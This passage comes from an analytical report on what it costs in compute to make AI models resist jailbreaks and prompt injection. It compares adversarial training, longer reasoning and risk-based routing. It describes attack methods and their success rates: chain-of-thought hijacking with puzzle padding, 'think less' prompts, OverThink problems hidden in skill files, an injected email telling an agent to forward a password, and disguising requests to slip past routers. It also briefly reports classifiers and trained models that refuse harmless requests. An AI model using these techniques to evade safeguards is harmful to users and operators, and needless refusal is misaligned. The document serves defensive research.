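The 2,000 tokens are an assumption. Pythia classifiers don't reason, so nobody has measured how much reasoning would protect them as well as adversarial training does. The earlier estimate for QwQ-32B, in which the odds of a successful prompt injection fell as $R^{-0.34}$, gives a rough idea. Cutting an ASR from 50% to 10% lowers the odds ninefold, which under that relationship takes about 630 times as many tokens, such as 63,000 instead of 100. The break-even volume would then be about 140 queries. This estimate mixes different models and attacks and extrapolates far beyond the tested range, but it suggests that 2,000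 tokens may be far too few to match the training.

The training also failed to protect models reliably when Howe and colleagues put the attack string at the start of the prompt. If reasoning could stop such an attack, the two methods would not be substitutes, and the formula would not apply.

Suppose a large assistant has 100 billion parameters and its developer uses $10^{24}$ FLOPs for adversarial training to save 1,000 reasoning tokens per query. The reasoning would take $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per query, so the training would break even after 5 billion queries. A service with 10 million queries a day would reach that volume in 500 days, and one with a billion queries a day would reach it in five days.

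Most of the gap between 4,500 and 5 billion comes from the assumed amount of training. If the developer pre-trained the assistant on 10 trillion tokens, $10^{24}$ FLOPs would be a sixth of the pre-training compute. If robustness training instead took 0.001% of pre-training compute, which was enough for the spam classifier, the break-even volume would be 300,000 queries. An assistant faces far more kinds of attack than a spam filter, so it probably needs a larger share, but how much larger is unknown.

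There may also be a limit to how much reasoning training can replace. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that most individual techniques can shift at most one to two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference while keeping performance the same. That estimate is about ability and may not hold for robustness.

A developer also has to decide before knowing how many queries the model will receive. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* treats the number of tokens a model will generate as random, which gives both an expected saving and a probability of breaking even. The expected saving can be positive even when the model is unlikely to break even. Suppose the large assistant has a 90% chance of receiving 1 billion queries and a 10% chance of receiving 100 billion. The average is 10.9 billion, more than twice the break-even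 volume, so training saves compute on average, but there is a 90% chance that it uses more compute than it saves.

### Using a larger model instead

A model $k$ times as large uses as much extra compute on each query as $(k-1)(P+A)$ reasoning tokens, where $P$ and $A$ are the lengths of the prompt and the answer. If it saves more reasoning than that, and the developer trains it on the same $D$ tokens as the original, the break-even volume is

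$$Q^*_{\text{scale}} = \frac{3(k-1)D}{R-(k-1)(P+A)}.$$

For the Pythia model and queries of 1,000 tokens, doubling the model's size to save 2,000 reasoning tokens per query would break even on compute after 900 million queries, 200,000 times as many as for adversarial training. If the larger model saved only 1,000 reasoning tokens per query, it would never break even.

The case for scale is weaker for agents, because they read much more than they write. In the benchmark runs used for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, the model read about 100 tokens for each one it wrote. A developer can store the results of processing text the model has already read, but a larger model still needs more compute for all new text. If robustness is the only goal, adversarial training is therefore a better use of compute than scale wherever the training works.

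### How long the training lasts

Adversarial training takes less compute than reasoning only if the model answers more than $Q^*$ queries before the developer needs to repeat the training. If that happens after $L$ days and the model answers $q$ queries a day, $qL$ must exceed $Q^*$. The large assistant would need to answer about 14 million queries a day if the developer had to repeat the training after a year, and 56 million if after 90 days.

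New attacks can quickly make training out of date. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which attacks adapted to 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although success rates were near zero in the original tests. New models can also end the benefit. If a developer had to repeat the training for each model, the training for Opus 4.8 would have had only about two months before Opus 5 to save more compute than it used.

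Retraining would take much less compute if the developer reused old attacks. In He and colleagues' experiments on a Llama classifier, the GCG search for attacked examples took more than 99% of the compute for adversarial training. Reusing attacks would probably give weaker protection, as it did when *MixAT* tested training on attacks that did not adapt to the model.

The benefit of reasoning may not carry over to the next model either. In browser use, thinking made Opus 4.6 slightly more robust but made Opus 4.8 much less robust.

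### Needless refusals

Adversarial training can also make a model less useful, which reduces what the developer saves. Suppose it makes the model refuse an extra share $h$ of harmless queries, each refusal loses $V$ in value, and $c_R$ is the cost of the reasoning the training saves on each query. With everything measured in money, the break-even volume becomes

$$Q^* = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{c_R - hV}.$$

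If $hV$ is at least as large as $c_R$, training never pays for itself. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced GPT-6 model, and bills reasoning as output, so 1,000 reasoning tokens cost a customer one cent. If each needless refusal loses 20 cents of business, training that makes the model refuse another 5% of harmless queries cancels the whole saving from skipping that reasoning.

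Whether this matters depends on the method and on what users ask. Howe and colleagues' classifiers usually kept or improved their accuracy on clean inputs, so their $h$ was about zero. But in *MixAT*'s test of GCG-based training, refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose by 65 percentage points. If such requests made up 1% of a service's traffic, the overall refusal rate would rise by 0.65 points, which would reduce the saving in this example by 13%.

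### Reasoning the developer already uses

Many developers already have their models reason to get better answers, so $R$ should include only the extra reasoning tokens needed for robustness. If the large assistant needs 1,000 reasoning tokens for robustness but already uses 800 on its ordinary work, $R$ is 200 and the break-even volume rises from 5 to 25 billion queries. If it already uses 1,000, robustness requires no extra tokens, and training can't recoup its compute by reducing reasoning. Training may still be worthwhile against attacks that reasoning doesn't stop.

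This situation is now common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and none of them turns reasoning off. Raising the effort for robustness alone can still be expensive. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $0.82 per benchmark task for GPT-6 Astra at low effort, and up to four times as much at other levels. For Claude Fable 5.1, the average was $4.47 at low effort, and costs varied up to 2.9-fold across effort levels. A customer who already uses the highest setting for difficult work pays nothing extra for any robustness it adds, but tests of current models show that it may add little or none.

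### Falling prices

A developer pays for training now and for reasoning later, when reasoning will probably cost less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models.

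Even a slower fall can change the decision. If traffic stays constant and the cost of the extra reasoning falls by a factor of $g$ each year, its total cost over all future years is

$$\int_0^\infty c\,g^{-t}\,dt = \frac{c}{\ln g},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a year's reasoning at today's prices. With a 13-fold fall, all future reasoning would cost as much as 0.39 years of it does today, or about 142 days. The large assistant with 10 million queries a day needs 500 days' worth at constant prices to break even, so its training would never pay for itself.

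That is probably too pessimistic about training. Prices for a given score fall partly because newer and smaller models reach it. A developer who switches to one of these models can't assume that it resists attacks as well when it reasons. Prices at the top of the market have also fallen more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, only 20% less than the price of Fable 5.1.

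If the developer keeps the same model, improvements in chips are a safer guide to future costs. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, training the large assistant would pay for itself after about two years instead of 500 days. Better chips also make attacks and the next round of training cheaper.

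A FLOP may cost more in reasoning than in training, even on the same day, because a model that writes one token at a time usually leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle than training does. If a FLOP of reasoning cost three times as much, training would break even at a third of the query volume calculated from FLOPs alone.

### How long the user waits

Users have to wait for reasoning however cheap it is, because the model writes each token after the one before. At a speed of $s$ tokens per second, the added wait is

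$$t = \frac{R}{s}.$$

The table shows the wait and the price for 1,000 extra reasoning tokens. The speeds come from Artificial Analysis, and the prices are Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices. OpenAI charges more for very long inputs. Anthropic's fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

| Model | Tokens per second | Added wait | Price per million output tokens | Added price |
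|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max effort | 103 | 9.7 s | $40 | 4 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 258 | at least 3.9 s | $80 | 8 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 54 | 18.5 s | $50 | 5 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | – | $10 | 1 cent |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | – | $0.50 | 0.05 cents |

Models can reason for much longer than 1,000 tokens. At max effort, Fable 5.2 took 232 seconds to begin its answer, enough time to write about 24,000 tokens at its measured speed. GPT-6 Astra took 214 seconds at max effort, compared with a median of 16 seconds for models in its price range, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra took 2.5 seconds.

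An agent that takes 50 steps and reasons for an extra 1,000 tokens at each step would finish eight minutes later at Fable 5.2's speed. This may not matter for a coding job that runs overnight, but a voice assistant can't pause for ten seconds before each reply. Adversarial training adds no tokens and so no delay, so a developer might prefer it for such a product even at volumes far below break-even.

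Some models are fast enough that extra reasoning adds little delay. Mercury 2, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, generated 939 tokens per second, so 1,000 more tokens would take it about a second. But a developer can't make a slower, more capable model that fast just by changing a setting.

### Reasoning without writing it out

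Another way to reduce the wait is latent reasoning, which means training a model to reason in its internal activations instead of in text. The best evidence comes from safety classifiers, separate models that check whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Classifiers that write out their reasoning tend to be more accurate than those that don't, but they are slow.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, started from a classifier that writes an argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. They trained a new classifier, LR-Guard, that uses 32 special tokens in place of this text. The software adds these tokens to the prompt, and the model processes them all in one forward pass. Training pushes the activations at these tokens to be similar to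 those that the original classifier produces as it writes its arguments.

On an H100 chip, the time per prompt fell from 9.8 seconds to 0.5, a 19.4-fold speedup. In batches of 50 prompts, the speedup was 10.9-fold, because the chip was already sharing work between prompts. LR-Guard scored higher than the original classifier on six of nine accuracy tests. It missed 3.3% of the jailbreak prompts in a set from outside its training data.

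*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports similar gains from a classifier that feeds its internal states back into itself one step at a time. It was as accurate as a classifier that reasons in text, but ran 12.9 times as fast and used 22.4 times fewer tokens.

Latent reasoning moves part of the compute used for reasoning from inference to training. If it worked as well in the large assistant as in the classifier, the 1,000 extra tokens would shrink to about 45, and the break-even volume for adversarial training would rise from 5 billion queries to 112 billion. Whether it would is very uncertain, because an assistant has to write a good answer rather than just choose a label. These results also provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to the classifier.

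### Who pays

In computer security, the work factor is the effort an attacker needs to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, rather than to prevent every one. Reasoning on every query is an inefficient way to do this, because the developer spends compute on honest queries too, while attackers spend it only when they attack.

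Reasoning about every query can add far more compute for the developer than for the attacker. QwQ-32B's longest reasoning took about $10^{15}$ extra FLOPs per query and raised the attempts per successful prompt injection from 1.5 to 4. Suppose that one query in 10,000 contains an injection and that the attacker writes each one with a 7-billion-parameter model that processes 1,000 tokens. For each successful attack, the developer would use about $4 \times 10^{19}$ extra FLOPs, over a million times the attacker's extra $3.5 \times 10^{13}$.

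The more queries a model answers, the less compute adversarial training takes per query. Over 100 billion queries, the large assistant's adversarial training would average $10^{13}$ FLOPs per query, a twentieth of the compute for 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

Who pays for the reasoning depends on the type of attack and how the developer charges. Someone who tries to jailbreak a model through a service that bills by the token also pays for the model's reasoning. At Fable 5.2's prices, 1,000 extra tokens per attempt would add $400 to the cost of 10,000 attempts. In a prompt injection, the victim usually pays. When users have a flat-rate subscription, the developer pays in either case.

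Reasoning about every query can still be worth the cost if successful attacks do enough harm. Suppose that reasoning adds 1,000 tokens per query at a cost of one cent, that one query in 10,000 is an attack, and that the reasoning lowers the ASR by 10 percentage points. The service would then spend $1,000 on reasoning over 100,000 queries to prevent one successful attack. That is worthwhile if the attack would have emptied a company's bank account, but not if it would only have produced mildly offensive text. Reasoning only about risky queries would cost less, provided the developer could recognise them.

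## Can an assistant reason longer only on risky requests?

An assistant can avoid most of the compute that long reasoning takes by using it only on requests that look risky. This works well against attackers who don't adapt, but attackers who learn to make their requests look harmless get only short reasoning, which does little to stop them. Current assistants do vary how long they reason, but mostly by how complex the task looks, not how risky it is.

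The model can decide for itself when a request needs longer reasoning, if it has been trained to do so. Separate software called a router can also read the conversation and choose which model or setting should answer. Or the operator, the business that builds a product on the model, can raise the reasoning effort for certain topics or before the model uses certain tools, such as one that sends payments.

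### Training the model to decide

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adjust how long it reasons about safety. Their method, Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS), starts with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. They first fine-tuned it on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 1,000 harmful prompts. They kept this stage light so that the model's replies would stay varied. Some of the examples were unsafe, but this stage only had to teach the model what reasoning looks like.

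The second stage was reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was

$$
r = r_f \times
\begin{cases}
r_s & \text{for harmful prompts,}\\
r_n & \text{for harmless prompts,}
\end{cases}
\qquad
r_s =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } m < 0.1,\\
1-m & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

$r_f$ is 1 if the reply marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 if it doesn't. $m$ is the highest harm score, from 0 to 1, that a moderation classifier gives the answer on any topic. $r_n$ is a separate model's rating of how helpful the answer is, also from 0 to 1.

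When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, refusing always scored well, so the model's replies became very short and it began to refuse harmless requests too. The researchers therefore mixed in harmless prompts, half of which only sounded harmful, such as a request for a tutorial on making a clearly fictional parody account of a public figure.

The score does not reward longer reasoning, but the length of the model's reasoning came to vary by topic. On a set of unsafe requests, the model used an average of 290 reasoning tokens on hate speech, 306 on help with crimes, 372 on potentially inappropriate topics and 457 on advice it might not be qualified to give. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reasons more when a request is ambiguous. Ambiguous requests are not necessarily the most dangerous, however, and help with crimes got a third less reasoning than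 unqualified advice. A simpler explanation may be that the model plans more when it has more to write, since its answers ranged from 165 tokens on hate speech to 609 on advice.

The table compares TARS with a model that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the same prompts, with the same training compute.

| Measure | TARS | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: replies that finished their reasoning | 69% | 92% |
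| GCG: ASR when the reasoning finished | 7% | 17% |
| GCG: ASR when it did not | 16% | 21% |
| PAIR: replies that finished their reasoning | 99.9% | 95% |
| PAIR: ASR when the reasoning finished | 6% | 27% |

Over all replies, GCG succeeded about 10% of the time against TARS and 18% against imitation. The attack tried to make the model write a harmful answer where its reasoning should have started, because aiming at the final answer would have taken too much compute. A longer or better-aimed search might therefore succeed more often.

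The researchers measured needless refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Raising the share of harmful training prompts from 10% to 90% made the TARS model safer, but the model also refused more of these questions and reasoned less. Across the mixtures of training prompts, TARS balanced safety and helpfulness better than imitation or the same reinforcement learning without reasoning. It also did better than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model about five times its size.

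These comparisons are good evidence that learning to reason about safety helps a small model. They don't show whether *varying* the length of reasoning helps, because Kim and colleagues did not compare TARS with the same model reasoning for a fixed length on every prompt. All the tests also used single messages, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or agents.

### What deployed assistants do

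Claude models decide whether to think about each request based on how complex the input is and whether reasoning would improve the answer, according to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers. They may answer a simple factual question without thinking. The guide doesn't mention risk as a reason to think for longer.

Operators influence this decision with the effort setting, which has five levels from low to max, according to Anthropic's *Effort*. On Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, operators can't turn this adaptive thinking off, but the model can still skip it on a given step. At any effort level, Claude may respond without thinking when it is only processing tool results. This is a security weakness because prompt injections usually arrive in tool results.

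On recent Claude models, an operator can also change the effort for a single message. This keeps the stored results of processing the earlier conversation, whereas changing the overall setting can discard them, and the model must then process the conversation again. Anthropic suggests matching effort to the complexity of the task, but an operator could also raise it for risky topics.

OpenAI has gone further in routing by risk. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists the factors behind the router's choice: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests to think hard. The router learned from signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Training on these signals is unlikely to make a router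 good at spotting attacks.

In September, OpenAI announced that it would also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) justifies this by saying that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router works message by message and switches models only temporarily. Detecting distress is easier than detecting attacks, since people in distress seldom word their messages to fool a router.

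The routing has since become less widespread. In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. In March 2026, paying users could still turn on the "Auto-switch to Thinking" setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The October notes on GPT-6 describe reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High, but no routing by risk.

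OpenAI also improved the default model, which helps even when the router misses a risky message. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

For the most dangerous topics, developers route requests by risk, but not to longer reasoning. Fable 5 and 5.1 run classifiers on every request and pass many flagged requests, such as those for help with malware, to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* acknowledges that these classifiers also block legitimate work. OpenAI runs an additional automated check on some cybersecurity and biology requests to GPT-5.6. While users wait for the result, they may be able to retry with Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use the check. Both developers rely partly on the weaker model being able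 to do less harm, which is a different protection from careful reasoning.

### What a router saves

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of queries are attacks, and that a router detects a share $d$ of these but also wrongly flags a share $w$ of honest queries. If every flagged query gets long reasoning, the share of queries with long reasoning, $f$, and the average ASR, $\rho$, are

$$
f = \pi d + (1-\pi)w,
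\qquad
\rho = d\,\rho_{\text{long}} + (1-d)\,\rho_{\text{short}}.
$$

Let 1% of queries be attacks, and let the router catch 95% of them with 5% false alarms. Then 5.9% of queries get long reasoning. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time against short reasoning and 2% against long, the average ASR is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

Giving every query long reasoning would reduce the ASR to 2%. The router therefore provides 95% of the benefit for about 6% of the extra reasoning compute. If short reasoning takes 200 tokens and long reasoning takes 5,000, the average query uses 483 tokens instead of 5,000. Most users would also avoid the longer wait.

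Honest queries make up 84% of those that get long reasoning, because attacks are rare. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the share of queries with long reasoning from 5.9% to 1.9%, so a more precise router saves a lot of compute. Running the router on every query reduces the saving slightly.

All of this assumes that longer reasoning makes the model more robust. In browser use, Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 17.8% without thinking and 31.5% with it, so a router that sent 95% of attacks to the thinking mode would raise the average ASR to 30.8%. A developer should therefore test both settings on the kind of attack the router is meant to catch.

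### An attacker who evades the router

The 2.9% figure is an average over attacks that aren't designed to evade the router. If attackers learn to get half of their attacks past it, the ASR rises to 11%. If they get all of them past, it returns to 20%, the rate without long reasoning.

If the router misses one attack in 20, an attacker using trial and error needs about 20 tries on average to find a prompt that gets short reasoning. If the same disguise also gets other requests past the router, the attacker can reuse it and then needs only five attempts per successful attack. An attacker who didn't reuse a disguise would need about 34 attempts per success, or 50 if every query got long reasoning.

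The search is easier if the attacker can see which path each prompt took, and assistants often reveal this. Turley wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Claude's apps show a notice when a request moves to another model. Anthropic also tells API customers how many thinking tokens each response used, since it bills them for those tokens.

Disguising a harmful request so that the router classifies it as harmless may also make the model more likely to answer it. When Zaremba and colleagues used a program to remove the signs of bad intent from harmful requests, o1 models answered them however long they reasoned. Attacks chosen to look harmless could therefore succeed more than 20% of the time on the short path, although a disguised request may no longer get the information the attacker wants.

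The search can also be detected, since the router flags 19 of the 20 tries. When an account sends many potentially risky cybersecurity or biology requests, OpenAI can temporarily apply its additional checks to every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the topic. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output. Both measures make the search harder, though an attacker can spread it over many accounts.

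### Why risk is hard to judge in advance

A router has to classify a request before the model has reasoned about it, but recognizing a harmful request may itself take reasoning. If the router could classify requests perfectly, the developer could refuse the attacks and would not need long reasoning to resist them. Long reasoning is most useful on requests that a quick check can't classify, which are also the ones a router is most likely to misroute.

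A judgement made before reasoning can still carry some information. Kim and colleagues looked at the TARS model's activations after it had read a prompt but before it had reasoned. GCG attacks and harmless XSTest questions were further apart in these activations than in those of models trained in other ways. But GCG strings are often gibberish, so this is weak evidence that a model can recognise a well-written attack before reasoning.

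The evidence that a request is risky may also lie outside the current message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, even if those signs were in another conversation. OpenAI therefore has a model write short safety summaries of relevant earlier conversations and keeps the summaries for a limited time. On difficult tests across several conversations, its updates improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the rates, so the remaining failure rate could be small or large. The summaries cover only these two areas, and an attacker who divides a request between unconnected accounts would leave no shared history to summarize.

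An agent may encounter a risk only after the router has decided how long it should reason. If a user asks for a summary of the day's email, the request is harmless, but the agent might open 20 safe messages and then one containing an instruction to forward a password. A router that reads only the user's request will choose short reasoning even though the task is risky. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 and 5.1 address part of this problem by checking everything the model reads, including files and search results. However, they check for topics such as malware and biology, which an instruction to forward an email may not involve.

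### Protecting requests on the short path

A developer can limit the damage from routing errors by giving every query a minimum reasoning budget. The table suggests how much this could help, based on applying Hoang and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B to the router from the example.

| Reasoning on the short and long paths | Average reasoning tokens per query | ASR if the router catches 95% | ASR if every attack evades it |
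|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 3,843 tokens | 279 | 4.7% | 91% |
| 484 and 3,843 tokens | 682 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 3,843 tokens for every query | 3,843 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The higher minimum uses about 2.4 times as many reasoning tokens as the bare router, but less than a fifth as many as long reasoning on every request. It reduces the worst case from 91% to 7%. These numbers come from a single jailbreak on a model trained to recall its safety rules, and a minimum budget would do less for a model that gains little from its first few hundred tokens. An operator also can't set an exact minimum with Claude's effort levels, because Anthropic describes them as a signal to the model rather than a strict token budget.

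For agents, the developer can require longer reasoning before consequential actions, such as sending money, deleting files or sharing private data. Because the action itself triggers the reasoning, an attacker can't avoid it by making the request sound innocent. This approach also catches risks that appear midway through a task. If two of an agent's 50 steps are consequential, adding 1,000 reasoning tokens to each of those two uses 2,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for all the steps. The per-message effort setting on recent Claude models makes this practical. Using low effort for consequential actions would save compute but wouldn't be worth the risk, as Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at that level in long agent prompts.

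This method fails if the harm comes from a series of small steps, none of which seems consequential. The model also still has the injected text in its context when it reconsiders, and may already have treated that text as the user's instruction.

In a jailbreak, the harmful step is usually the answer itself, so any reassessment has to happen before the user sees it. This has become harder for ChatGPT because, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 can start to answer while it is still thinking. Reasoning that finishes later can correct or stop the answer, but the user may already have read the harmful part. A separate output check has a similar limit if it runs while the text is appearing, as Anthropic's classifiers do when they block a response partway through.

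Alerts for unusually short reasoning need the least compute, since they only compare a response's thinking tokens with the usual number for similar tasks. They could reveal an attack that gets the model to reason less about a complex request. But they would miss an attack disguised as a simple question, because short reasoning is normal for simple questions. They would also flag many correct refusals, because a model may need little reasoning to refuse an obviously harmful request. The TARS model, for example, reasoned least about hate speech. An alert would be more useful if it fired only when the model had reasoned briefly and then taken a consequential action or given a detailed answer on a dangerous topic.

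## What happens when the attacker can change or read the model's reasoning?

Longer reasoning protects a model only if the model uses it to apply its rules. Attackers can make a model reason too briefly, distract it with an unrelated problem or make it use more compute for each answer. If they can read the reasoning, they may also find secrets or dangerous instructions that the final answer leaves out. Most of the gains from reasoning described earlier come from tests that scored only the final answer.

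### Making the model think less

Models are often easier to attack when they reason briefly, so an attacker can try to shorten the reasoning first. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack and tested one version using many-shot prompts with 64 examples. The attack greatly reduced o1-mini's reasoning and succeeded much more often than a standard many-shot prompt. It shortened o1-preview's reasoning less, and that model resisted it much better. The researchers warn that a different prompt might still fool o1-preview.

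The developer can see the attack's effect by counting the reasoning tokens. Logging only the effort setting would not reveal it, because o1-mini reasoned less than its setting called for. Zaremba and colleagues also checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the reasoning. In most cases the amount of reasoning hardly changed, and in some it grew.

Many services let users or API customers choose a lower effort setting, for good reasons such as saving time or money. An attacker can choose the lowest setting too, and so may not need a trick to shorten the model's reasoning. An alert for unusually short reasoning won't help, because the customer asked for it. On GPT-OSS-20B, a customer who could choose very short reasoning would raise the single-attempt ASR of the jailbreak described earlier from 0.2% to 91%.

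In a prompt injection, the attacker usually can't change the reasoning effort setting, but the user or operator may already have lowered it. The most relevant attack success rate for a developer to publish is therefore the one measured at the lowest effort a customer can select.

### Making the model waste its reasoning

Very long reasoning can also be a sign that an attack has worked. At each effort setting for the o1 models, Zaremba and colleagues compared the 5% of cases with the most reasoning to the median case. Attacks succeeded more often in the longest cases at every setting except the lowest. The researchers call this failure "nerd sniping", slang for distracting someone with a problem they can't resist, and they think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops.

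Longer reasoning can help on average even if attacks succeed more often in the cases where the model reasons longest. Suppose that at low effort an attack succeeds in 40% of the longest 5% of cases and 20% of the other 95%, and that at high effort the rates are 30% and 10%. Raising the effort then cuts the average attack success rate from 21% to 11%.

The comparison also doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures, because a confusing prompt could both lengthen the reasoning and make a mistake more likely. Cutting the reasoning short on the same prompts would help separate the two explanations. But Zaremba and colleagues found that their program for rewriting attacks sometimes succeeded by distracting the model, which then reasoned for an abnormally long time.

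*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used such distraction deliberately, padding harmful requests with harmless puzzles that often kept the target model reasoning for more than five minutes. On 100 requests, the attack success rate was 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for o4-mini, 100% for Grok 3 Mini and 94% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates allow for repeated attempts, because an attacker model revised each prompt based on the target's replies. The best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models reached between 22% and 69%, depending on the model.

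The press article *AI reasoning models that can 'think' are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports success rates for this attack that come from a separate pilot in the paper, which did not use the puzzle attack. In the pilot, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests to one open model, s1-32B, and measured how often it complied. The rate was 27% with minimal reasoning, 51% at natural length and at least 80% with extended reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning to a short placeholder in the minimal condition and encouraged longer reasoning through the prompt in the extended condition.

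The rise from 51% to 80% could therefore be partly due to the change in wording. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that forcing DeepSeek R1 models to reason beyond their natural length made their replies safer, and Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning hardly changed refusals of plain harmful requests. The pilot is good evidence that longer reasoning can weaken refusals in one model, but it is not good evidence that this happens in general.

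Zhao and colleagues controlled better for wording in their measurements inside Qwen3-14B. They found an activation pattern that drives refusal and measured its strength after 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the same puzzle. As the reasoning got longer, this refusal signal weakened for harmful requests but barely changed for harmless ones. The model also paid less attention to the harmful part of the prompt. The researchers call this refusal dilution. However, they measured an internal signal, and the effect on the model's answers could differ in size.

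Raising the effort setting did not clearly reduce the puzzle attack's success rate against GPT-5-mini. The attack succeeded on 36 of 50 requests at minimal effort (72%), 38 at low (76%) and 34 at high (68%). In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, the model could use extra reasoning to work out which text to ignore, but here it can spend that reasoning on the puzzle instead.

### Making each answer more expensive

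Some attackers want the model to answer correctly but use much more compute. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid harmless but laborious problems in material that a model reads while helping a user. The model worked on these problems and then answered the user's question as usual, so the user would notice little wrong except a delay.

The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens before and during the attack, and the share of correct answers or passed software tests. The coding attacks used skill files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task.

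| System | Task | Reasoning tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Questions about short passages | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% |
| o1 | Questions about current facts | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% |
| GPT-5 | Questions about short passages | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% |
| GPT-5 | Questions about current facts | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Coding | 186 → 795 | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Coding | 225 → 622 | 100% → 100% |
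| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | Coding | 722 → 9,175 | 100% → 100% |

The largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, for o1 on short passages, mainly because o1 normally needs so little reasoning for that task. Under attack, it used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on all five question sets, so the hidden problem added a roughly fixed amount of work. For Codex and Claude Code, counting only reasoning tokens understates the extra compute, because the agents also wrote extra files to solve the hidden problem. Their other output roughly quadrupled, to about 10,000 tokens.

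Newer models do not always use fewer tokens under attack. GPT-5 used far fewer than o1, but among Claude models the number rose from 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 3,900 for Fable 5. At $50 per million tokens, the attack would add at most about 20 cents to the cost of each Fable 5 answer. Fable 5 may also reason more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without an attack, so the comparison doesn't show that it is easier to distract.

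Users can also attack a service directly. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking questions that provoke very long reasoning. Across ten models, the replies averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions. On a flat-rate subscription, the provider pays for these tokens.

These attacks can also reduce the service available to other customers. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, 10% of requests were malicious and replies could be up to 32,000 tokens long. The malicious requests took up 64.3% of the compute time and roughly halved the service available to everyone else, so on average each used about 16 times as much compute time as an ordinary request. But the attack has less effect in some settings. When Kumar and colleagues tried it on o1 in a question-answering test, the number of reasoning tokens rose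 by no more than a fifth.

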